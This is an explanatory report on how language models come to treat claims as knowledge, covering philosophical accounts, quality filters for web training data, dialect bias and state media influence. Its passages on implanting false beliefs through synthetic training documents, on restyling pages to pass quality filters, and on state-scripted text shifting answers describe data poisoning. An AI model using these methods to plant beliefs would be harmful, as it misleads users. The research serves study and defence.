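# How foundation models come to treat some claims as knowledge: the epistemic norms in their data, training and evaluation

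## What it means to say that a model treats something as knowledge

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses. This report is mostly about language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask them about medicine, history, law and cooking, and the answers depend on which text developers chose to train on, which answers they rewarded and which they counted as correct. With each choice, developers take a position, often without stating it, on what is worth believing. An epistemic norm is a rule about what to believe, whom to trust or when to assert something ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge).

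Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next piece of a huge body of text, much of it from the web, from what came before. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next piece more probable. This objective does not distinguish true sentences from false ones. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. Developers train it on sample answers, or train it to give answers that raters prefer over alternatives or that pass automatic checks, such as whether a sum is correct. To compare the resulting models, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule and, usually, a reference answer that the scorer treats as correct.

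### Accounts of knowledge

An old account with roots in Plato defines knowledge as justified true belief. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Mary, who thinks there are five oranges on the table because she counted them. There are five, so she knows it. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier published cases that fit this definition but in which the belief seems to be true only by luck. In a well-known case of this kind, a man looks across a field, mistakes a dog for a sheep, and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but he can't see it. His belief is true and justified, but he is right by accident.

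Reliabilism holds that a belief counts as knowledge if it is true and came from a process that usually yields true beliefs, even if the believer can't give reasons for it. This standard is easier for machines to meet, since a good track record might be enough. But reliabilism also has trouble ruling out beliefs that are true by luck, because the man in the field was misled by his eyesight, which is a fairly reliable process.

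Most of what anyone knows comes from other people. Testimony is a claim that a hearer accepts on someone's word because she cannot check it directly, such as the date of her own birth. J. L. Austin, whom Fierro and colleagues cite, thought that believing other people is an essential part of communicating. Philosophers disagree about whether the hearer needs separate evidence that the speaker is reliable or may trust the speaker until something looks wrong. Either way, she grants the speaker epistemic authority, which means she treats the speaker's word as a reason to believe. A language model depends on testimony during pretraining, when it has only other people's words to learn from, and its users often cannot check its answers either.

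Fierro and colleagues rewrote five philosophical accounts of knowledge as conditions on a language model. They first define belief. A model believes a claim *p* if it assigns *p* high confidence compared with the alternatives (for example, Berlin rather than Hamburg as the capital of Germany). A stricter notion, belief⁺, also requires the model to believe everything that follows logically from *p* and nothing that implies *p* is false. The researchers also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a little over a third computer scientists, to rate informal versions of the five accounts from 1 to 5. Respondents first read an invented story in which a scientist proves that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*. In the table, ratings of 4 or 5 are agreement and ratings of 1 or 2 are disagreement.

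| Account | When a model knows *p* | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | *p* is true and the model believes⁺ *p* | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | *p* is true, the model believes *p*, and the model or its inference supplies a justification | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic, with no further analysis | the model's "knowledge bank" includes *p* | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
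| Intellectual virtue (close to reliabilism) | *p* is true, the model believes *p*, and the belief arises only from aiming at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Correct prediction | the model probably has true belief⁺ in *p* and in the relevant claims that believing *p* leads it to believe | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

Whether a model counts as knowing something depends on the definition of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues asked a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whether platypuses are mammals, and it answered yes. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that a platypus is not a mammal, so the model fails the true-belief test. It passes the justification test because, when asked to explain step by step, it listed the features of mammals and noted that a few mammals lay eggs. It also passes the prediction test, because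 "mammals do not lay eggs" is right nearly all the time. The true-belief condition looks too severe here. Nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs, and many people who know what a platypus is would say offhand that mammals do not lay eggs.

Much research on what models know has used a far weaker test than any of these. The researcher gives the model a sentence with a gap, such as "The capital of Germany is __", and credits it with knowing the fact if it fills the gap correctly. Fierro and colleagues point out that a model may write Berlin there but Hamburg when the sentence is reworded.

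When the survey asked whether language models have knowledge now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. When asked whether such models could have knowledge in theory, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists said yes. The team recruited volunteers through mailing lists and personal contacts, and the respondents were thinking of models from 2024 or earlier. The results are better evidence of how far the two professions differ over the word "knowledge" than of what current systems can do.

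### Four signs in a model's behaviour

Because the definition of knowledge is unsettled, it helps to use criteria that an outsider can observe. A model treats a claim as knowledge to the extent that it states the claim without hedging, maintains it when a user challenges it, uses it in further reasoning, and selects it over a rival claim.

A user asks a model what oven temperature to use for a cake, and it replies "350°F" (about 175°C), without "usually" or "I think". She objects that her grandmother always used 450°F, but the model keeps its answer. When she asks for a program to run a smart oven, without mentioning a temperature, the model sets the cake button to 350°F. Then she pastes in two recipes, one at each temperature, and the model recommends the 350°F recipe.

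In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues made a model treat a false baking temperature much as it treats knowledge. They further trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 machine-written documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that described a world where people bake cakes at 450°F, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. They repeated this with other false claims, 24 in all, training on one claim at a time. They then gave the models tasks that depended on the claim but didn't mention it, such as writing an oven program or estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. The models mostly relied on the false claim. They also mostly maintained it through a four-turn debate with a second model that argued against it, and when the researchers warned them in a prompt that their training had included something false. When asked to find the error in a passage that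 stated the false claim, they usually missed it. The models held on to the false claims less well only when the claims were the most blatantly false.

So a false claim can carry all four signs. Because the signs don't establish whether a claim is true, "treats as knowledge" is a weaker phrase than "knows". A model can also show some of the signs without the others. When Slocum and colleagues stated the falsehood in the model's instructions, without retraining, the model used it in tasks but often abandoned it under pressure. Another model, trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used that law to solve physics problems but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text.

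Models sometimes give up even elementary facts when challenged. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) pressed models with appeals to friendship and general sceptical arguments, but gave them no evidence against the facts. Newer models resisted longer than older ones, but none held to the facts throughout. The test was strict because it counted suspending judgement as giving way, and the team did not try the same conversations on people. Preferring the better claim can also cause problems. According to *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026), when a user states a belief that rests on a false claim, models often correct the claim but fail to acknowledge that the user holds the belief.

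Whether a model should hedge depends on how often it is right. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. If a model gives 90% confidence for each of a hundred answers, about ninety should be correct. A well-calibrated model could give the usual temperature for baking a cake without hedging, and still hedge about how long the cake will take in an oven it has no information on.

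### Whether a model can believe anything

One might object that a language model treats claims as knowledge only metaphorically, because it has no beliefs. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) warns that words such as "knows" and "believes" carry philosophical assumptions and encourage people to see these systems as more human-like than they are. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) treats talk about chatbots as a form of make-believe.

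*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) gives the most sweeping version. They describe text generation as a random walk in which the model repeatedly computes probabilities for the next piece of text, given everything so far, and samples one. Because true and false continuations come from the same distribution, they argue, the model has no internal means of testing or withdrawing a claim. They compare this process with human judgement at seven stages and find a gap at each: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own uncertainty) and value. They use the term "epistemia" for what results when people rely on such systems: plausible language replaces evaluation, and users feel that they know something without having judged it. This can happen even when the answer is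 correct, as when a cook gets the right temperature from a model without judging whether it is right.

Their conclusion does not follow on some theories of belief. Interpretationism, for example, holds roughly that to have a belief is to behave in a way that an interpreter can make good sense of by attributing that belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that every viable theory of this sort implies that language agents (programs whose actions a language model directs) have beliefs and desires. The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein respond to the objection that a system with only text as input could never understand sentences about the outside world. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, more cautiously uses the term "quasi-beliefs", which describes the behaviour and leaves open whether the belief is real.

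Whether such a description works is something that one can test, and Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did so. They gave each model 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, games of Werewolf (in which players try to find a hidden enemy), and predictions of social science experiments. For every case they sent 16 prompts. Some asked how probable something was, others asked for a decision, and some of the decisions came with explicit stakes. They then supposed that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, stood for the model's degree of belief in that case. For each yes-or-no decision they fitted

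logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(*z*), with β > 0,

where logit(*x*) is log(*x*/(1 − *x*)), and α and β belong to the prompt and stay the same from case to case. The formula forces "yes" to become more likely as *z* rises. If a model's answers hang together, the *z* inferred from some of them should predict the others.

For the most capable models, the predictions put the held-out answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Asking one of the best models for a single probability captured over 90% of that predictive power. Weaker models did much worse, and their behaviour changed with the wording. They often acted only at a higher probability when the same choice was worded as a bet.

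Quattrociocchi and colleagues claim that a model's statements of uncertainty are linguistic constructions with no signal of confidence behind them, and that greater scale brings no epistemic structure. These experiments count against both claims, because the stated probabilities predicted the decisions, and did so better in more capable models. The deeper claim survives, since a sceptic could accept every number and still deny that the models believe anything, as Smolin and Wilder themselves say. Their tests covered one-off questions with two possible answers, and a model can be coherent without being right or well calibrated. It is also unclear whose belief *z* would be. When they had a model start reasoning about the same case several times, about half of the variation in its probabilities came from which line of reasoning it had started on, so at least part of the "belief" belongs to a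 particular conversation. We can describe a model's behaviour without settling these questions, because the four signs alone are enough to judge whether it treats 350°F as knowledge.

In *Beyond Epistemia*, Cabitza and Colombo (2026) accept the warning about fluent answers but think it rests on an unfair comparison between a person supported by instruments, colleagues and institutions and a model on its own. Without that support, they argue, people also reason from correlations and misjudge their own certainty. They contrast a clinician who consults a bare chatbot with one who uses the same model inside a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, shows where sources conflict and requires her signature before anything enters the record. The text generator may be nearly identical in both cases, but the second answer is backed by the guideline and the clinician's sign-off.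 This seems right for the hospital, but it is less reassuring for the cook at home, who reads one answer and starts cooking without any of these checks.

### How a design can embed a norm

The claim that a design embeds an epistemic norm can mean three different things. First, the designers may have intended the norm, as when a developer decides that its model should give standard kitchen advice and writes this into its model specification, the published document on how the model should behave. Second, the best-scoring behaviour may imply the norm, whatever anyone intended. If a cooking benchmark accepts only "350°F", a model scores best by giving just that figure and gets no credit for the more careful answer that it depends on the cake and the tin. Third, users may adopt the norm, for example if they stop expecting reasons after months of bare figures. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity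 of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) describes something similar among researchers, whose use of machine learning can lead them to make subtle methodological choices that affect the aims of their science.

A familiar objection is that artefacts such as model weights cannot contain values, because only people value things. This is true of norms that designers intended, where the values are the developer's and the question is whether the design carries them out. The objection does not apply to norms implied by a scoring rule, because these are claims about which answers earn the most points, and anyone can check them by counting. Claims about users need evidence of what people do after using a system. The objection is useful as a reminder that none of these claims establishes another. A benchmark that rewards unhedged answers does not prove that its makers prefer such answers or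 that users have changed their habits.

Designers can also pass on assumptions they don't notice they are making. Kraft (2025), in *On Knowledge in AI*, asks whether AI systems deserve the epistemic authority they receive, and finds that their engineers take a "view from nowhere", which treats knowledge as neutral and independent of who produced it. One result is the hope that adding facts from Wikidata, a crowd-edited database, will make language models less biased as well as more accurate. But Wikidata's contributors are mostly men and its outlook is Western, and Kraft's analysis shows that models with these facts added still have biases.

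Kraft connects such gaps with epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for a wrong done to someone in her capacity as a knower. In what Fricker calls testimonial injustice, prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves, as when a doctor discounts a woman's account of her own pain. In hermeneutical injustice, a gap in shared concepts keeps people from making sense of their experience or explaining it to others. Fricker's example is women who suffered sexual harassment before the term existed. Hermeneutical injustice applies fairly directly to training data, since a database or a body of text can lack the concepts that a group needs. Testimonial injustice applies less directly because it requires a prejudiced hearer. A program that sorts web pages has no prejudices in the ordinary sense, though it can still give some people's statements less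 weight for reasons unrelated to whether they are right.

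## How filters decide which web pages are good enough to learn from

Developers who train a model on the web have to decide which pages to leave out. Many start from Common Crawl, a free archive dating back to 2007 that contains lecture notes and news alongside adverts, spam and gibberish. Simple rules remove the worst of it. Developers often then use a quality classifier, a small model that scores every page, and drop the pages that score too low. The model being trained may therefore miss good testimony on the dropped pages.

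Developers tend to keep their filters secret, but anyone can inspect the one used for FineWeb-Edu, a dataset released in 2024 by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data. Meta used the same general technique for Llama 3, and Microsoft used it for Phi-3, but neither published the resulting data.

### From the web to FineWeb-Edu

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe each step in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They started with 96 snapshots of Common Crawl and removed adult sites, pages that didn't seem to be in English, and near-copies of other pages in the same snapshot. They also applied layout rules, one of which drops a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation. They released the remaining text, about 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), as FineWeb.

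To find the educational pages in FineWeb, they had Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 randomly chosen pages from 0 to 5. Running Llama on every page would have cost too much, so they trained a small classifier to imitate its ratings. An embedding model turns each page into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and the classifier predicts the rating from a weighted sum of those numbers. They fitted the weights on 410,000 of Llama's ratings and used the other 50,000 to check the predictions. They then ran the classifier on all of FineWeb, rounded each score to a whole number and dropped every page below 3. That left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb.

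On the 50,000 pages held back for testing, the classifier reached an F1 score of 82% at identifying pages that Llama had rated 3 or higher. F1 rises when a classifier selects more of those pages and fewer of the others. The score therefore measures how well a small model imitates a large one, but not whether the large one rated the pages sensibly.

Llama followed a written prompt in which a page collects points one at a time:

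| Point | What a page needs to earn it |
|---|---|
| First | Some basic information on an educational topic, even if adverts surround it |
| Second | Some material relevant to education, though it may be superficial, disorganised or off the usual standards |
| Third | Coherent text that suits educational use and introduces key concepts from school curricula |
| Fourth | Clear and consistent writing, like a textbook chapter, with little irrelevant matter and nothing too advanced for grade school |
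| Fifth | Outstanding value for teaching at primary or grade school, with detailed reasoning and no complex or non-educational content |

Llama then had to justify the total in up to 100 words. Penedo and colleagues aimed the prompt at school level so that Llama wouldn't favour highly technical pages such as the abstracts of research papers.

The prompt doesn't instruct Llama to consider whether the page is accurate, who wrote it or how the writer knows. Llama may well mark down a page with a glaring error anyway, since such a page is poor teaching material. The criteria equate knowledge with what schools teach, which is general, settled and neatly set out. But much knowledge is local, recent, still in dispute or too hard for a twelve-year-old. The developers openly set out to favour educational text. They may not have intended to give less weight to what people have learned from experience,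 but the third, fourth and fifth points have that effect.

Suppose a farmer writes on a forum: "I lost two cows to bloat the spring I put them on wet clover. Now they get hay first and don't go out till the dew's off. Six years and I haven't lost one since." The advice is sound, because cattle that fill up on wet clover can develop a dangerous build-up of gas, and feeding hay first lowers the risk. If the page passes the layout rules, the classifier would probably give it the first point and perhaps the second. The page is unlikely to earn the third, since few school curricula cover bloat in cattle. The filter would therefore discard it with a score of 1 or 2.

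Suppose a children's worksheet says that cows have four stomachs, when they actually have one stomach with four compartments. The filter would probably keep the worksheet because it is coherent, written for the right age group and about a school topic.

### The filter behind GPT-3

Earlier filters relied on examples rather than written criteria. OpenAI trained a classifier for GPT-3, released in 2020, to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages shared in upvoted Reddit posts from ordinary Common Crawl pages. The more a page resembled the trusted text, the higher it scored.

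In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Articles from larger schools, and from schools in wealthier, more urban and better educated areas, scored higher. Each effect was modest. A doubling of local home values, or a rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees, went with an increase of one percentage point in a school's average score. All the social factors together explained about 14% of the variation between schools. The sample wasn't random, since it covered only schools that used a particular website template.

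Subject and style mattered more. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Pieces that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower than comparable pieces that didn't. The farmer would lose marks here too for telling readers that he had seen the thing himself, which a hearer deciding whether to trust him would want to know.

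Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether the scores tracked factual reliability. They scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets that a fact-checking site rated reliable and 7,700 from outlets it rated unreliable, and found no significant difference between the two sets of scores (p = 0.085). With that many articles, a large difference would have shown up. The test is imprecise because the ratings apply to outlets, and an unreliable outlet can print accurate stories. Still, a filter that learns to recognize professional prose has no obvious way to detect that a professional-looking story is false, and it could also pass well-edited state media.

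The filter's scores didn't match other judgments of good writing much better. On essays from an English-language exam, the question a candidate answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's mark did. Pulitzer Prize-winning plays and poetry scored below amateur fan fiction.

### Same facts, different style

FineWeb-Edu's classifier judges pages directly on educational value rather than on their resemblance to trusted sources. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested whether it ignores style. They had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia. They told the model to keep every fact, date and name, add nothing, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions of each page with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two others released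 by Nvidia.

| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Share of pages that passed only after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The shares in the last column come from the paper's main text and use a threshold of 3. The abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, and the paper's table lists only mean scores, so the exact share is uncertain. Even at a threshold of 4, about 1% of the rewritten pages passed FineWeb-Edu's classifier.

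Rewriting raised some pages' scores considerably. A post by someone who had enjoyed a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it scored 0.52. The rewritten version, which had a heading about the preparation of a notable cup of tea and replaced "I" with "a user", scored 2.76, which FineWeb-Edu would round to 3, a passing score. A post inviting readers to reply to a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79. The score of a lesson plan on binary code, which already read like teaching material, barely changed (4.17 to 4.15). The average score rose in all 26 subject areas tested.

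The prompt gives points for clear and coherent writing, so making a page clearer should raise its score a little. But the tea page shouldn't have reached 3, because the written criteria require a page with that score to introduce key concepts from school curricula, and the rewriting added none. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz worry that someone could use this weakness to slip propaganda into training data by formatting it well.

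The experiment has limits. The rewriting model must have made some mistakes, as the researchers acknowledge. They also tried only one style, so perhaps any clean-up by a language model would raise the scores, even if the result didn't read like an encyclopedia. And more than nine in ten pages got the same decision in both versions, so something other than style, probably the subject, decides the outcome for most pages. The average gain of 0.3 would not get the farmer's post accepted if it had scored 1.5, but it would if the post had scored 2.3, even though the advice about clover would be the same in both versions.

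### Whether people would rate the pages differently

The classifier's bias toward high scores might be its own, or it might have learned it from Llama. To find out, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz gave master's students 100 pages and the original prompt, and three students rated each page. Their ratings averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, so at least part of the bias seems to come from Llama. But the researchers had picked pages whose classifier scores changed most after rewriting, then balanced them across Llama's ratings, so the gap on ordinary pages could be much smaller.

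*Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, Brack and colleagues, 2025) reports a more reassuring result. The team gave the FineWeb-Edu prompt to 15 people with backgrounds in subjects such as computer science, physics and English. In a pilot, some had misunderstood the task even with written criteria, so the team trained everyone first. Three people then rated each of 511 pages, and at least two of them agreed on 78.5% of the pages. On a few pages the ratings differed by more than 3 points, and the team judged the educational value of these pages to be highly subjective. Strong language models ranked the pages in much the same order as the people did.

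These results can both be right, because a model can rank pages sensibly and still score them all too high. Ali and colleagues argue that the ranking is what matters for filtering. That holds if a developer keeps, for example, the top tenth of pages. But FineWeb-Edu uses a fixed cut-off of 3, so inflated scores let in pages that the written criteria would exclude. Agreement between people and models shows that both can apply the prompt, but not that the prompt describes what is worth learning. Ali and colleagues then applied the same English criteria, about what suits an English-speaking grade school, to web pages in 35 languages.

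### What a high score means

Many classifiers still work like GPT-3's. Developers choose a small reference set they consider good, train the classifier to tell it from the general web, and keep the highest-scoring pages. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual explanation for why this helps, that the selected pages resemble the reference set, is not quite right.

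An ideal classifier of this kind gives a page *x* the score

s(*x*) = p_ref(*x*) / (p_ref(*x*) + p_web(*x*)),

where p_ref is how common such a page is in the reference set and p_web is how common it is on the web. Say that news reports make up 2% of the reference set and 1% of the web, while geometry proofs make up 0.4% of the reference set and 0.05% of the web. A news report scores 2/(2 + 1), or about 0.67. A geometry proof scores 0.4/(0.4 + 0.05), or about 0.89, even though the reference set has five times as many news reports. A page does well by being rare on the web as much as by being typical of the reference set.

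To test the effect on models, the team trained small models on web text filtered more and more strictly, using several reference sets in turn. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' results on ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions. If the filtered pages had come to resemble the reference set, the models should also have become better at predicting its text. They improved at first, then got worse as the filtering became stricter. With two of the reference sets, the strictest filtering produced models that predicted the set less well than a model trained on unfiltered text. ARC-Easy itself was the only reference set with which both measures kept improving, and no other set gave better ARC-Easy results.

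Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether the scores measure quality in a more general sense. They reasoned that if some text is better to learn from, training on it should help a model predict worse text too. When they made text worse by scrambling the order of its tokens, training on less scrambled text usually helped a model predict more scrambled text. They found no such pattern when they ranked text by the classifier's scores. They conclude that filtering is mainly useful for removing bad pages in bulk, and that it should be seen only as a way to align training data with the benchmarks.

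This analysis doesn't apply directly to FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which learned from ratings and had no reference set. But the analysis does suggest what happens to the farmer's post under filters like GPT-3's. The post resembles millions of other forum posts, most of them worthless as training data, and that resemblance lowers its score whatever it says about clover.

### What the filter leaves out

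Penedo and colleagues published some evidence of what their educational filter removes from FineWeb to make FineWeb-Edu. The filtered dataset has a larger share of pages on education, history and culture than FineWeb, and a smaller share on business, law, entertainment and travel. They also compared how well a model trained on each dataset predicts other texts, measured by perplexity (lower is better). The FineWeb-Edu model did better on research papers from one large archive (23.4 against 32.3) and worse on Reddit posts (29.9 against 23.8). It also did slightly worse on Wikipedia's agriculture articles (15.0 against 13.9), so the loss extends beyond forums.

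The largest gap was on tweets. Perplexity rose from 247 to 575 on a set associated with African American English, and from 99 to 192 on a set associated with white Americans. Tweets of all kinds are very different from textbook prose, but the model started out worse on the African American English set and worsened more there.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 sets of training text for African American Language, the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use. An automatic detector found it in about 0.03% of a sample of FineWeb documents and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu documents, roughly a thirtieth as large a share. The detector is not very accurate. Native speakers checked texts it had flagged in another dataset and found features of the variety in fewer than half. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names, which an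 educational filter ought to remove. Some of the drop may therefore come from removing junk, and people would have to read the FineWeb pages to find out how much.

The team then ran 16 filters, including FineWeb-Edu's, on web texts in African American Language and in what they call White Mainstream English, the variety common on Wikipedia. Thirteen gave lower scores to the African American Language texts. Two of the three exceptions were trained on Wikipedia, which is evidence against the simple explanation that Wikipedia's style drives the bias. The two groups of texts also differed in length and probably in subject, so dialect may not explain the whole gap. Most of the filters scored transcripts of everyday African American conversation above song lyrics and tweets. But few such transcripts exist online, where African American Language appears mostly in the kinds of text that score worst.

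### Whether better benchmark scores justify the filter

The developers defend filtering by arguing that it works. Penedo and colleagues trained otherwise identical models, with 1.71 billion weights, on 350 billion tokens from each dataset. Replacing FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu raised the score on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions, from 33% to 37%, and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on the next best public dataset needed about 300 billion.

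This is good evidence that the filter caused the gains. They are worth having because a model that answers more science questions correctly is more useful to a student, whatever one thinks of the prompt. Much of what the filter drops is also useless.

These gains are weaker evidence that the filter finds the pages most worth learning from. Llama selected pages that suit school teaching, and the benchmarks then tested the models on school and exam questions. The larger of the two gains came on ARC, which is closest to the level the prompt describes. Benchmark results also shaped the filter. Penedo and colleagues tried several thresholds and chose 3 because it gave the best trade-off between knowledge benchmarks and others such as HellaSwag, which tests how well a model completes descriptions of everyday situations. They had to make a trade-off because no single scale of quality serves every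 purpose.

Filtering and evaluation overlap even more in a multilingual project. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to find good pages in many languages, using a multilingual version of MMLU among their examples of good text. They then judged the models trained on the selected pages partly on benchmarks of the MMLU family. On Chinese, the average score across all benchmarks was 40.2% without filtering and 42.4% with it, and the score on one version of MMLU rose from 27.7% to 29.9%. The researchers say they can't tell whether their classifier detects meaning or only formatting that the example datasets share across languages.

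But the same results suggest that filtered models learn more than how to handle exam questions. The largest Chinese gain, from 35.5% to 41.9%, came on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, which was not among the examples of good text. Scores on a set of Chinese exam questions fell slightly. So resemblance between the filter and the test can't explain all the gains, and removing noise probably helps with many tasks.

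No one yet knows how much of FineWeb-Edu's gain comes from better content and how much from a match in style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz changed the style of pages but didn't train language models on the results, and Penedo and colleagues trained models on pages that differed in both style and content. One could separate the two effects by training one model on forum posts and another on textbook versions of the same posts, then asking both models questions in each style.

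Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only models without post-training, and only on academic benchmarks. They say that tests closer to how people use language models might be more reliable. A question on such a test might be what to do about cows on wet clover. Deas and colleagues see the same problem with dialect, because the benchmarks that guide developers' choices are unlikely to contain African American Language, so developers can filter it out without lowering their scores.

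## Whose accounts are plentiful in the training text and whose are missing

A filter can only choose among pages that have already been collected. Crawlers, the programs that collect them, download whatever is online, free to read and open to automated visitors. A model learns a little from every page it trains on, so an account that appears on a million pages usually affects it more than one that appears on ten. A ministry that publishes constantly therefore gets more weight than a village that publishes nothing, without any check on whose account is more accurate.

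Availability therefore works as an epistemic norm, roughly "believe what many free pages in a major language say". Few developers would defend the norm in those words, and most never chose it, but it follows from how they gather text. Wide agreement is often a sign of truth, but it is good evidence only if the sources are independent. A hundred newspapers that print the same script from a ministry count as one source.

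### State media in Chinese training text

That example is close to what happens in China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department scripts some news articles that both party and commercial newspapers print. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) used six studies to trace how such text affects AI models. They gathered 530,694 scripted articles and added 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping's political thought. They call the combined collection "state-coordinated media".

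One study searched for text from state-coordinated articles in CulturaX, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl that contains about 190 million Chinese documents. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles. People who looked at matched pairs generally suspected copying. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese total. The share was close to that average for documents about football or the weather, but ranged from 3% to 24% for those that mentioned political leaders and institutions.

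When the team searched for state text and Chinese Wikipedia text in the same way, documents matching the state text outnumbered those matching Wikipedia by 12 to 1. The ratio rises to about 41 to 1 if only documents from Wikipedia's own site are counted, but that exaggerates the difference because other sites copy Wikipedia too. Only 12% of the documents matching state text came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked all those sites would keep most of the copied text.

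Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so study 2 looked for traces of state text in the models' output. The team picked the 1,000 20-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text. They gave several GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether the model produced nearly the same ending. The models did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. By the team's estimate, the state phrases were harder to predict than the others, so predictable wording doesn't seem to explain the matches. The test shows that the models probably saw this text, but not how much of it they saw, because models memorize only a small part of their training data.

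### From the training text to the answers

Study 3 is the only one of the six that changed a model's training data. The team took Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on very little Chinese text, and further pretrained copies of it on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One copy got state-scripted news, another got state-controlled but unscripted news on similar topics and from similar dates, and another got ordinary web pages. The team then trained every copy on the same English examples of how to answer questions, and had GPT-4o judge which answers about China were more favourable to the Chinese government.

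The copy trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on 64,000 web pages answered yes. The copy trained on unscripted state news answered no and described the system as a hybrid. The copy trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

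This is causal evidence, because the copies differed only in the documents they were trained on. It is weaker evidence about commercial models. Llama was trained on the articles at the end of its pretraining, when new text has the most influence, whereas a commercial model's training would probably mix them in with everything else. The team repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but that doesn't remove this difference.

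If commercial models have learned from the same text, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Study 4 tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. The team translated the answers into the same language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable one without knowing which language each was first written in. They chose the answer first written in Chinese 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time on other questions, the latter close to the 50% expected from guessing.

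The team then used language models as judges so they could test more systems. The Chinese answer won 72.6% of the comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for the more capable GPT-4o. It won 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. Study 5 found the same pattern with questions that real users asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, taken from a collection of ChatGPT conversations and two Chinese question-and-answer sites.

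Because the team controlled the language of each question, studies 4 and 5 show that asking in Chinese causes more favourable answers, but not why. State-coordinated text is one explanation, but people writing in Chinese may also favour China for their own reasons, and developers may post-train their models differently in different languages. Study 3 gives some support for the influence of ordinary Chinese writing, since the web pages shifted the model too. But those pages come from an internet that the government censors, so the state's influence is hard to separate from the writers' own views.

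Study 6 extended the comparison to 37 countries. Each is home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language, so its media probably supply much of the text in that language. The team asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in the national language, then compared the results with the Reporters Without Borders press freedom index. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language favoured the people in power.

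This result is correlational, as the team says, and countries with controlled media differ from the rest in many other ways. Two checks make it more convincing. The pattern remained when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language. It also appeared only for questions about the country itself, not for questions about the United States or China, so answers in these languages aren't simply more polite about every government.

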